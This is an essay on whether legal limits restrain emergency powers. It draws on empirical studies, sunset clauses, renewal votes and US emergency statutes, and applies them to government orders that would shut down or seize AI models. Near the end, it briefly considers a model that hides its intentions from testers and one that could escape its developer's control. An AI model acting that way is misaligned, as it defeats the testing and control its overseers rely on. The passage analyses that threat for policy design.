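This view was also tested in Weimar Germany, when Prussia's ousted ministers went to court. In October 1932 the judges let the national government keep control of the Prussian administration but held that the ministers retained some of their rights, including the right to represent Prussia in the upper house. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, compares three theorists on the case and sides with Hermann Heller, who argued against Schmitt in court and held that legality has to serve democracy. Better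 judges might have ruled fully for Prussia, but by then the national government had run the Prussian police for three months, and it is doubtful that it would have handed them back.

Dyzenhaus shows that an emergency power can be subject to law, which refutes Schmitt's claim that it can't. How often governments comply is a separate question, which political scientists and economists have tried to answer with data.

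### Do wider powers save lives?

The main argument for wide emergency powers is that they prevent deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this argument on natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. They scored each country's constitution from 0 to 1 on two scales. One measures how easily the government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it, and how many grounds are allowed. The other measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They estimated how deaths varied with these scores, holding constant the number of people affected, national income, type of government and region.

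More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more power. In a model of the logarithm of deaths, the coefficient on the power scale was 0.81, so a country one standard deviation higher on the scale had about 16% more deaths from a disaster of the same size. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, but deaths were also higher where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one.

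Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but their own checks give some reason to doubt this. If governments were abusing emergency powers, the link should be stronger in years when they had declared an emergency, but they found no significant difference. The pattern also comes almost entirely from comparing countries. The model explains 79% of the variation between countries but only 4% of the variation within a country over time. A badly run state might have both a permissive constitution and a poor rescue service without either causing the other.

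Earlier studies don't settle whether law can bind a government in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite one that found less repression in countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions, and another that found more human rights abuse where those provisions bound the executive more tightly.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That figure is relative, so if a democracy's risk of decline were 4% in an ordinary year, it would be 7% in an emergency year. The estimate is somewhat sensitive to method, since the paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put it at 59%.

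The main caveat, implied by the fever in that first edition's title, is that a state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause. Leaders are more likely to declare one if they want to weaken the courts or face the kind of unrest that endangers democracies anyway. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, written for general readers, Lührmann and Rooney give the example of Turkey, which observers no longer consider democratic. Its president declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, but press freedom there had been shrinking for years. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay, finds no robust body of evidence in the wider literature that terrorist attacks lead to democratic decline.

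### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 came close to a natural experiment because it hit nearly every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. *This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) examined the declarations day by day in 158 countries. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so would give them more power. An increase of 0.1 on the paper's scale of emergency powers roughly doubled the odds of a declaration on any given day, in democracies as well as autocracies. The number of infections was also a strong predictor, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Governments seem to have responded both to the danger and to the power they would gain.

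Many governments got what they wanted without declaring an emergency. Among democracies where a declaration brought few extra powers, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41% of those with strong ones. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. The study also found that governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to arrest or obstruct journalists, one form of the abuse feared from such declarations.

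In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of the pandemic and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that courts reviewed measures, legislatures supervised governments and passed new laws, and regional governments pushed back. Ginsburg and Versteeg judged this closer to James Madison's ideal of strong checks and balances than to Schmitt's view. Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret the same court rulings as evidence that governments kept overstepping. Both descriptions can be true, because a ruling against a government shows that it exceeded its powers and that somebody was able to say so. The second fact is more useful for designing safeguards.

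The survey may not carry over to AI, however, because an AI emergency would probably resemble a national security crisis. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that the older, more pessimistic theories came from such crises and fit pandemics badly. In 2020 anyone could see the death counts, and a lockdown needed the cooperation of mayors, regional governors and millions of citizens. In June 2026, by contrast, the government told Anthropic of a threat without specifying it, and needed the cooperation of only one company.

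V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that scores democracies, tracked violations during the pandemic. Its policy brief lists nine kinds, including discrimination and the expansion of executive power without a sunset clause and oversight. According to *COVID-19 and democratic resilience*, 44 states had committed major violations by July 2021, and 30 of them were autocracies. Of the 30 countries with only minor violations, 22 were democracies. The number of states with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports 80 election postponements in two years, mostly in the first months, and about twice as many elections held on schedule. These figures are encouraging about democracies, but they don't show how much was due to emergency laws rather than to other features of democracies.

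### How often do governments break the rules?

Counting violations tests emergency law more directly. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declared emergencies, or about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it illegally, broke the constitution during it, or prolonged it past the legal limit. Schmitt would have expected a higher share. But the other 87% don't all show that law restrained governments, because compliance is easy where the constitution allows nearly everything.

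Autocracies broke the rules on emergencies more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, violations were also more common in countries where a second chamber had to approve the declaration than in those without this requirement. The difference between democracies and autocracies reversed in the pandemic. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was better.

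These results are less paradoxical than they sound, because a strict rule gives a government more ways to break it, and a country with independent courts and newspapers is more likely to discover violations. A ruler without legal limits has none to violate, so counting violations tends to make weak constitutions look better than they are. The second-chamber result is therefore not a reason to leave out the second chamber.

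### The selection problem

Countries choose their own limits, and whatever led them to those choices may also affect how their governments behave. Ideally, a researcher would avoid this selection problem by assigning strong limits to some countries by lottery and waiting for a crisis.

A country's reasons for adopting strict limits on emergency powers can distort findings about whether those limits work, in either direction. A country with honest officials and confident judges may adopt strict limits and then behave well largely for other reasons, which makes the law look more effective than it is. A country that has suffered a dictatorship may adopt them because it rightly distrusts its own politicians, and the law then looks useless if those politicians abuse their powers. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, contrasts Mexico, which has declared a state of emergency once,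 in 1942, with Egypt, which has lived under one almost continuously, although both countries have safeguards on paper.

Statistical controls for income, region and type of government adjust only for measured differences between countries, and nobody has a good measure of whether a defence minister would obey a judge. Comparing one country before and after a change in its rules would be more convincing, but constitutions change rarely, and often after an upheaval that changes much else too.

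The studies also omit much of what the AI proposals contain. The scales that Bjørnskov and Voigt use don't measure how long an emergency may last or whether a court can review it. The two recommend time limits and later judicial review on the basis of history and good sense, not their regressions. Their data do modestly support keeping the list of triggering incidents short. Constitutions that allow emergencies on many grounds were associated with more deaths in disasters and, in the 2021 working-paper version of the study of unlawful emergencies, with more violations after domestic crises. All these studies concern powers over a whole country, and their yearly scores would barely change if a government wrongly shut down one company's model.

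## Do sunset clauses end emergency powers?

The cross-country data leave out time limits, so the evidence on sunset clauses has to come from the histories of particular laws, and it is mixed. Legislatures renewed nearly all the powers discussed below at least once. When a power did expire, it was usually because the government no longer wanted it or because legislators disagreed about something else. But expiry dates have sometimes given critics leverage they would otherwise have lacked to change what a law allows.

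### Who has to act

If an emergency power has no expiry date, opponents must pass a repeal to end it. In the United States, that requires both chambers of Congress and the signature of the president, who is often the person using the power. With an expiry date, supporters must pass a new law to keep the power, and opponents need only block it in one chamber. An evenly split Congress that could not repeal a permanent power will therefore let a temporary one expire. An expiry date has this effect only if renewal is difficult. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president needs only to publish a notice each year to renew an emergency.

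An expiry date can apply to the statute that creates a power or to a single order made under it. Suppose Congress set the AI Kill Switch Act to expire after five years. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue no new orders after that, but a shutdown order from the fourth year might stay in force, because the bill gives orders no end date and Congress often adds a savings clause, which preserves what officials did before a law expired. A 30-day limit on each order would end the shutdown, unless the Secretary issued the same order again on day 31. To prevent that, the law would also have to bar repeat orders based on the same facts, which Rasser's proposal does not do. It is similarly unclear whether the 150-day limit on emergency tariffs in US trade law stops the same tariffs from being imposed again.

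### How long does a renewable power last?

Suppose a power lasts for one period and continues only if a renewal succeeds, with the same probability *p* each time. It reaches a second period with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Its expected life is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*) periods.

If the probability of renewal, *p*, is 0.9 each time, a power lasts ten periods on average, which is ten years if it comes up for renewal every year and 300 days if it comes up every 30 days. The expected life rises steeply as *p* approaches 1, to 20 periods at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. How long individual powers last also varies widely. At 0.9, about half end within seven periods, but 35% last longer than ten.

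This makes short renewal periods look much better than long ones, but only if legislators are as likely to refuse a monthly renewal as a yearly one. Monthly votes could easily become a formality, and a shorter period helps only to the extent that the extra votes are real chances to refuse renewal. If a power still had a 90% chance of surviving each full year, each 30-day renewal would have a more than 99% chance of passing, and the power's expected life would be about nine and a half years.

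In practice *p* also changes over time. It may fall as fear fades and mistakes become known, rise as agencies hire staff and build systems around the power, or jump after an attack just before the deadline. Legislators also risk more blame for ending a power than for keeping it, because voters will remember who ended one shortly before a disaster but seldom notice the harm of keeping one too long.

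Differences between powers matter even if each has a constant *p*. Suppose half of all emergency powers have a 50% chance of being renewed each period and the other half have a 99% chance. The first group lasts two periods on average and the second lasts 100, so the overall average is 51. Applying the formula to the average chance, about 75%, would give only four. After five renewals, about 97% of the surviving powers belong to the second group. A long run of renewals may therefore mean that a power was always easy to renew, rather than that people gradually got used to it.

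### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he would let the president act alone for one week, or two if Congress was not in session. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would need a 60% majority, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A majority of its National Assembly can extend an emergency beyond 21 days for up to three months, and later extensions need 60%.

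Ackerman expected terrorist attacks to recur and worried about what a series of them would do to the law. In *This Is Not a War* (2004), a reply to his critics, he again warned that fundamental rights could be broadly and permanently destroyed. Under his scheme, a little over a fifth of the legislature could eventually end the emergency. The government would also have some reason to treat its opponents fairly, because it would need their votes in four months.

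As a made-up example of how much the rising threshold could matter, suppose the four kinds of vote succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The emergency powers would then last an average of about 4.4 months after the president's opening week. If every vote succeeded with probability 0.95, the average would be 38 months.

The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to having a separate constitution for emergencies. They doubted that lawmakers could keep emergency rule separate from ordinary law, and thought the ordinary constitution should apply at all times. They discussed the internment of Japanese Americans, most of whom had spent about two years in camps by the time the Supreme Court considered their cases in 1944. In one of those cases, Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that a ruling approving a military order would outlast the emergency. When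 an emergency power expires, the detainees are released, but the precedent remains. Gross similarly worried that emergency law spreads into ordinary law.

The objection is strongest against detention, which Ackerman would have allowed for limited periods without the usual evidence. It is weaker against withdrawing an AI model for 30 days, which imprisons nobody. Even so, officials and judges would treat the first few shutdowns as a guide to what counts as an emergency, and a sunset clause would not undo that. Ackerman's best answer is that the ordinary constitution had not freed the internees from the camps in those two years.

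A government could also get around his scheme, because the higher thresholds apply only to renewing an emergency. If it fell short of 70%, it could declare a new emergency and start again with a simple majority. President Hindenburg did something similar when he reissued his budget decree in 1930. And once 21% of legislators can block a renewal, they can demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

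### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, at the first serious review, it made 14 of them permanent. Similarly, the French parliament renewed the state of emergency of November 2015 six times, then ended it in 2017 after writing many of the powers into permanent legislation.

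The other two provisions kept an expiry date. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. Section 215 let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, such as business records. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces their deadlines. Adding one more brief extension in early 2006 brings the total to ten. Congress renewed the two provisions at nine of these deadlines, once a day late. They expired at the tenth, on 15 March 2020, after more than 18 years instead of the original four.

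Nine renewals out of ten match the *p* = 0.9 example exactly, though one history is too little to estimate a probability from. An expiry date doesn't commit later legislators to the original interval. Congress set a new date each time, so the periods varied from about five weeks to four and a half years.

The early renewals were also badly informed. From 2006 the National Security Agency used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public and many legislators did not know this when Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. The next deadline, in June 2015, gave reformers a chance to change the law. Senators blocked a short extension, the provisions lapsed for a day, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped a great deal, but only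 after the leak had shown legislators what they were renewing.

The final lapse was close to an accident. The House passed a renewal in March 2020 by 278 votes to 136, and the Senate passed its own version in May by 80 to 16. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. Even after the lapse, Liu explains, the powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date and to possible offences committed before it.

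### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, is a clearer example of how a statute and an order made under it can expire at different times. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. A special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time.

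Congress renewed Section 702, a surveillance power, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the House voted down both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that Trump wanted, and Congress extended the law for ten days, according to Michigan Public (2026). Congress then added about six weeks, in a bill that passed the House by 261 to 111, according to WYSU (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day. Congress had not missed a deadline for Section 702 since 2008, according to Shutt in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The immediate cause was Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the power with him in the post.

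The surveillance went on anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps every existing order in effect until the order's own expiry date. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the statute ended. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Yahoo had tried refusing in 2008, when an earlier law lapsed, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours reform, points out that the court ordered it to comply. In November 2026 the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

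This arrangement has some advantages. Congress could refuse a bad deal without immediately cutting off the agencies' intelligence collection. A former general counsel of the National Security Agency told KIOS that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk. Pressure from the deadline also won concessions. The House passed a renewal in April that included criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate refused to take it up in June by 47 votes to 52. However, legislators who thought they were voting on whether the programme would stop in June were mistaken. Demand Progress, a campaign group, had said before the first April deadline that it was real for the statute but not for the programme.

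Supporters of Section 702 have since looked for a way to avoid a separate vote on renewing it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority takes over in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also want a renewal by then. Congress used the same tactic in December 2009, when it put a PATRIOT Act extension into a defence spending law. This largely cancels the advantage that an expiry date gives opponents, because legislators who object to the surveillance must also vote against the defence budget.

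Congress may also vote without seeing the most relevant evidence. In its March ruling, the court reportedly found that search filters had let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The administration was supposed to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

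### Britain's Coronavirus Act

Most of the temporary provisions in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 were set to end after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether they should continue. If MPs refused, ministers had 21 days to end them. MPs agreed by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote that October. In March 2022 most of the remaining provisions expired on time. Ministers extended a few by six months, mainly to keep court hearings online.

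This law's sunset clause worked more nearly as its drafters intended than any other considered here, but the test was easy because by 2022 the government wanted to declare the pandemic over. The six-monthly votes were weaker than they sound because MPs had to keep or reject the temporary provisions as a package. An MP who disliked the power to detain people who might be infectious could not vote against it without also voting against help with sick pay. By March 2021 prosecutors had reviewed more than 200 charges under the Act and found that police had been wrong to bring any of them, but MPs still renewed the package. Ministers voluntarily gave up the detention power later that year.

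Refusing renewal would not have ended the lockdowns in England either, because ministers had imposed those under a public health law of 1984.

### Hungary's law without an end date

When the pandemic began, government decrees issued during a "state of danger" lapsed after 15 days under Hungary's constitution unless parliament authorised an extension. On 30 March 2020 parliament voted by 137 to 53 to authorise all such extensions in advance, for as long as the state of danger lasted. Viktor Orbán's government would decide when it ended. Parliament could still withdraw its consent, so in effect decrees now continued unless parliament objected, instead of lapsing unless it approved. Opposition parties had said they would support the bill if it contained a time limit. The government had hoped to fast-track the bill, which required a four-fifths majority. The opposition refused, but this delayed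 the bill by only a week.

Hungary's emergency law, which had alarmed much of Europe, ended in June 2020 after less than three months. Orbán's supporters took this as proof that the critics had exaggerated. But parliament created a new "state of medical crisis" at the same time, which the government could declare for six months and renew, on the chief medical officer's recommendation. In November 2020 the government declared another state of danger, and this time parliament authorised decrees for 90 days, then repeatedly renewed that authority. In May 2022 the government switched the justification to the war in Ukraine, and it was still ruling by decree in 2025.

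An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers when the person who wants them also controls the vote on renewing them. Hungary's emergencies with end dates lasted far longer than the one without an end date. Orbán's party controlled the government and two-thirds of parliament, so renewal was almost certain however long each period was.

### Would rising majorities have changed these votes?

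Ackerman's thresholds can be compared with the votes that legislators actually cast, although some would presumably have voted differently under his rules.

| Vote | For and against | Share of votes cast | Highest threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Act, September 2020 | 330–24 | 93% | 80% |
| Coronavirus Act, March 2021 | 484–76 | 86% | 80% |
| Hungary's law, March 2020 | 137–53 | 72% | 70% |
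| Section 702, 45-day extension, April 2026 | 261–111 | 70% | 70% |
| Section 702, renewal to 2029, April 2026 | 235–191 | 55% | Simple majority |
| Section 702, short extension, June 2026 | 198–218 | 48% | None |

Even if each renewal had required a larger majority, the British Act would have survived a full year into the pandemic, because the main opposition party supported it. Rising majorities protect a dissenting minority, so they don't help when the big parties share the same fear. They would have made more difference in the divided US House, where the long renewal of Section 702 fell short of 60%.

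In Hungary, the effect of the thresholds would have depended on whether they applied to votes cast or to all members of parliament. The 137 votes were 72% of those cast but only 69% of parliament's 199 members. Orbán's majority could have kept an emergency going alone for about six months if the thresholds applied to votes cast, and for about four if they applied to all members. A similar rule for AI should specify which basis it uses.

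### When the danger outlasts the clock

When a shutdown order expires, the dangerous model itself can come back, whereas the expiry of a surveillance power takes a tool from the government without increasing the threat. A model that could help someone design a pathogen on the first day of an order can still do so on day 31. Renewal could also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The Section 702 surveillance power lapsed because of a dispute about a housing official, which would also have ended a shutdown order that depended on the same votes. After the lapse, Trump said he would oppose a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

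How well a 30-day limit works depends on the danger. Some dangers are temporary. One official reportedly wanted Anthropic's models offline in June only until the government had hardened its own systems. Other dangers can be fixed, as with the classifier that Anthropic built within three weeks. A 30-day limit suits both kinds and encourages everyone to finish the work. It is much less suitable for a model that hides its intentions from testers, if nobody knows how to correct it.

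In principle, a permanent danger calls for a permanent law, and the emergency order only has to last until the legislature can pass one. But Congress may not be quick enough. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction. After the order expires, the developer can still keep the model offline voluntarily, and may fear lawsuits if it doesn't. This is reassuring only if the developer shares the government's concern.

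It would be better to make renewal depend on an independent finding that the danger continues, as Rasser proposes for his new agency. An unrelated political quarrel could not then lead to the model's release. But the finding has to be independent in practice. Hungary's medical-crisis law also required an expert's recommendation, but the expert was a government official. The Section 702 court is more independent, yet it approved another year of collection in the same ruling that reportedly found serious problems. That may have been right, since stopping the whole programme would have been drastic. Still, experts and judges also know they will be blamed if they end a measure too early.

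Evaluators can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a shutdown continues whenever they are unsure, it could last as long as the model has any commercial value, which may be less than a year. But if shutdowns end despite that uncertainty, some dangerous models will return to use. Evaluators should at least publish which tests the model failed, or tell the developer in confidence, so that the developer knows what to fix.

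Lifting the restrictions in stages would make the choice between keeping and ending them less stark. Outside testers could regain access after two weeks, vetted customers after a month and the public after two months, unless a new finding delays a stage. A mistaken release would then expose fewer people, and each stage would produce evidence for the next. The Commerce Department did something like this in June when it let named partners have Mythos 5 first, though it published no schedule. Somebody would still have to choose the vetted customers, a power Sam Altman objected to.

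Staged access works well against misuse, because the risk grows with the number of users, but it works badly against a model that might escape its developer's control, since a single tester could be enough to trigger an escape. A possible compromise for that danger, based on the transition clause in Section 702, is to keep the model off for one further fixed period if a renewal vote fails or doesn't take place. A nine-month extension would remove most of the pressure to decide, but two weeks would be enough to correct an accidental lapse, provided that nobody could use the extension twice.

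None of this justifies a long time limit for a takeover. If the government seized a model because it is dangerous, the government's control can expire while a separate order keeps the model closed to the public. The model can then return to its developer without being released to anyone else. Ending a takeover is difficult because officials could keep a copy of the model's weights, and nobody outside the government could easily check that they had deleted it.

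## Will legislatures use the oversight powers they hold?

Legislatures seldom end an emergency that continues by default. Between 1976 and early 2025, the US Congress ended one national emergency by law, and it needed the president's signature. Canada's House of Commons voted on an emergency within a week in 2022, and South Korea's National Assembly voted down martial law within hours in 2024. Both had stronger legal powers than Congress. But the outcome in South Korea also depended on members getting into the assembly building and on soldiers making only a limited effort to remove them.

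### Who needs how many votes?

If the legislature does nothing, an emergency measure lapses under an approval rule and continues under a disapproval rule. The difference is greatest where the president can veto the legislature's vote. The table assumes that every member of Congress votes and that the president wants the emergency to continue. It leaves out the vice president, who can break a tie in the Senate.

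| Rule | Votes that end the emergency | Votes that keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, with a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Disapproval, without a veto | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Approval | 218 representatives or 50 senators | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

If the president can veto a resolution ending his emergency order, he needs only a little over a third of one chamber to keep the order in force, whereas under an approval rule he needs a majority in both. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could, without any Republican votes, refuse to approve an AI order from President Trump, but they would need many Republican votes to end one over his veto.

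An approval rule must also guarantee a vote. Without an exemption from the filibuster, 41 senators could end any emergency by blocking the vote, and the leaders of either chamber could do so by never scheduling it.

### How the National Emergencies Act lost its main check

Congress originally meant to be able to end a national emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without needing 290 votes. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying how to end an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, and found that four emergencies were in force. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended these and set rules for new ones. It let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

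In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the legislative veto, which let Congress reverse executive decisions without passing a law. The case, *INS v. Chadha*, involved a foreign student who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him remain, and the House then used a power in immigration law to reverse that decision by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

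Congress changed the National Emergencies Act in 1985 so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes the sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, arguing that little would change in practice, because if both chambers opposed the president they would reach an impasse either way. This seems wrong, because the 1976 text let both chambers end an emergency without the president's agreement, while under the 1985 text it continues if he vetoes the resolution and Congress doesn't override him.

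Under *Chadha*, Congress can still require its approval for an emergency to continue. It can pass a law that gives the president an emergency power for 30 days, then extend that power by passing another ordinary law. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Aftergood, 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*). Congress has not enacted the bill, although a June 2026 draft shows that members are still trying (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *ARTICLE ONE Act*). An early version of a similar bill, the REPUBLIC Act, also restricted the president from redeclaring an emergency that Congress had failed to approve (U.S. Congress, 2024).

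### What Congress has done with the power it kept

Under the Act, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Frank Church, had helped to design the Act, twice reviewed the emergency over Iran and reported that it should continue. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review for the next 25 years. Congress has come to treat the clause as permitting a vote every six months rather than requiring members to consider one.

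In October 2005 a Democratic congressman introduced the first resolution to end an emergency, after President George W. Bush cited Hurricane Katrina to suspend a law on builders' wages. A committee had 15 days to deal with the resolution before its sponsor could try to force it to the floor, and Bush ended the emergency on day 14. He was also under pressure from his own party, so the deadline may not have been the only reason. But a disapproval rule can work if a president would rather retreat than have his supporters vote in public.

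In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had mostly refused to fund. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate vote, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both chambers voted to end the emergency again in September, but Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate fell seven votes short. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on taking office in 2021. If emergencies had needed approval from both chambers to continue, the House could have ended this one in its first month.

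By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

The veto explains only part of this. In July 2023 the House voted on whether to end five emergencies that supported sanctions on countries such as Libya and Syria, and none of the resolutions got more than 30 votes. Most members thought the sanctions were useful and would presumably have renewed the emergencies under an approval rule. Congress could have put the sanctions into permanent law instead, but it had no need to while the emergencies continued.

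Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by 24 June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and Trump renewed it in November 2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, though the total changes often. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Trump declared another emergency in August 2026, to protect the power grid from foreign equipment.

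The emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also still in force. In Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, says nobody decided that the sanctions powers in a companion order should be permanent, but letting them lapse was unthinkable and reopening them was difficult. Even a missed renewal may make no difference. According to the Brennan Center, a 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because a notice was mistimed, and the government then renewed it as usual.

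### How the House stopped counting days

Congress has also weakened its own fast track. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies to put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Democrats expected to force votes on the emergencies after the usual 15 days in committee. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn’t what it seems* (2025) reports that in March the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose, so the 15 days could not pass during that session. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) reports that Republicans used similar wording in April for the wider "Liberation Day" tariffs, and again in September.

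Democrats had done much the same in 2021, when their House majority suspended the fast track for resolutions to end the Covid emergency. The Senate passed two such resolutions in 2022, and the House took no action on either. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a statute cannot stop a House majority from suspending the fast track. This creates a commitment problem inside the legislature, because members promised in 1976 that future members would be able to force a vote, but later majorities suspended that power when it was inconvenient.

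The Republican block on floor votes to end tariffs ended in February 2026. Republican leaders tried to extend it to 31 July but lost by 214 to 217, with three Republicans opposed, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The next day the House voted by 219 to 211 to end the emergency over Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* called this a symbolic victory because Trump would veto the resolution. A month earlier, the House had failed to override his vetoes of two bills that had passed with more than two-thirds support, because many Republicans switched sides. The tariffs ended later in February, after the Supreme Court ruled against them.

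These votes cannot show exactly what Congress would do under an approval rule. One Republican who disliked the tariffs told Semafor that voting against them seemed more of "a political thing", since a veto was certain. If the vote could have ended the tariffs, he might have voted differently, and the White House would have put much more pressure on Republicans.

### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto, contains something close to an approval rule. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw them within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorises the operation. This deadline can be extended by up to 30 days if the troops need more time to leave safely.

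Presidents have interpreted the War Powers Resolution in ways that let them continue military operations past its 60-day limit. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. His lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it, although under the Resolution funding counts as authorisation only if the law expressly provides for it. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were too limited to be "hostilities".

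Trump offered a third reading in 2026. US forces attacked Iran on 28 February, and he notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", since there had been no exchange of fire after a ceasefire began on 7 April. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) notes that the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and that more than 50,000 American troops remained in the region. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that Trump also made clear in his letter that the war might be far from over. A day earlier, his defence secretary had made a different argument, that a ceasefire pauses the clock, which could then start again.

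Congress was in recess when the 60-day deadline for the president to stop the war passed. The Senate had rejected a sixth attempt to restrain the war the day before. *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that members disagreed about when the 60 days ended, or whether they had ever begun. Such a deadline is hard to enforce if legislators cannot agree that it has arrived.

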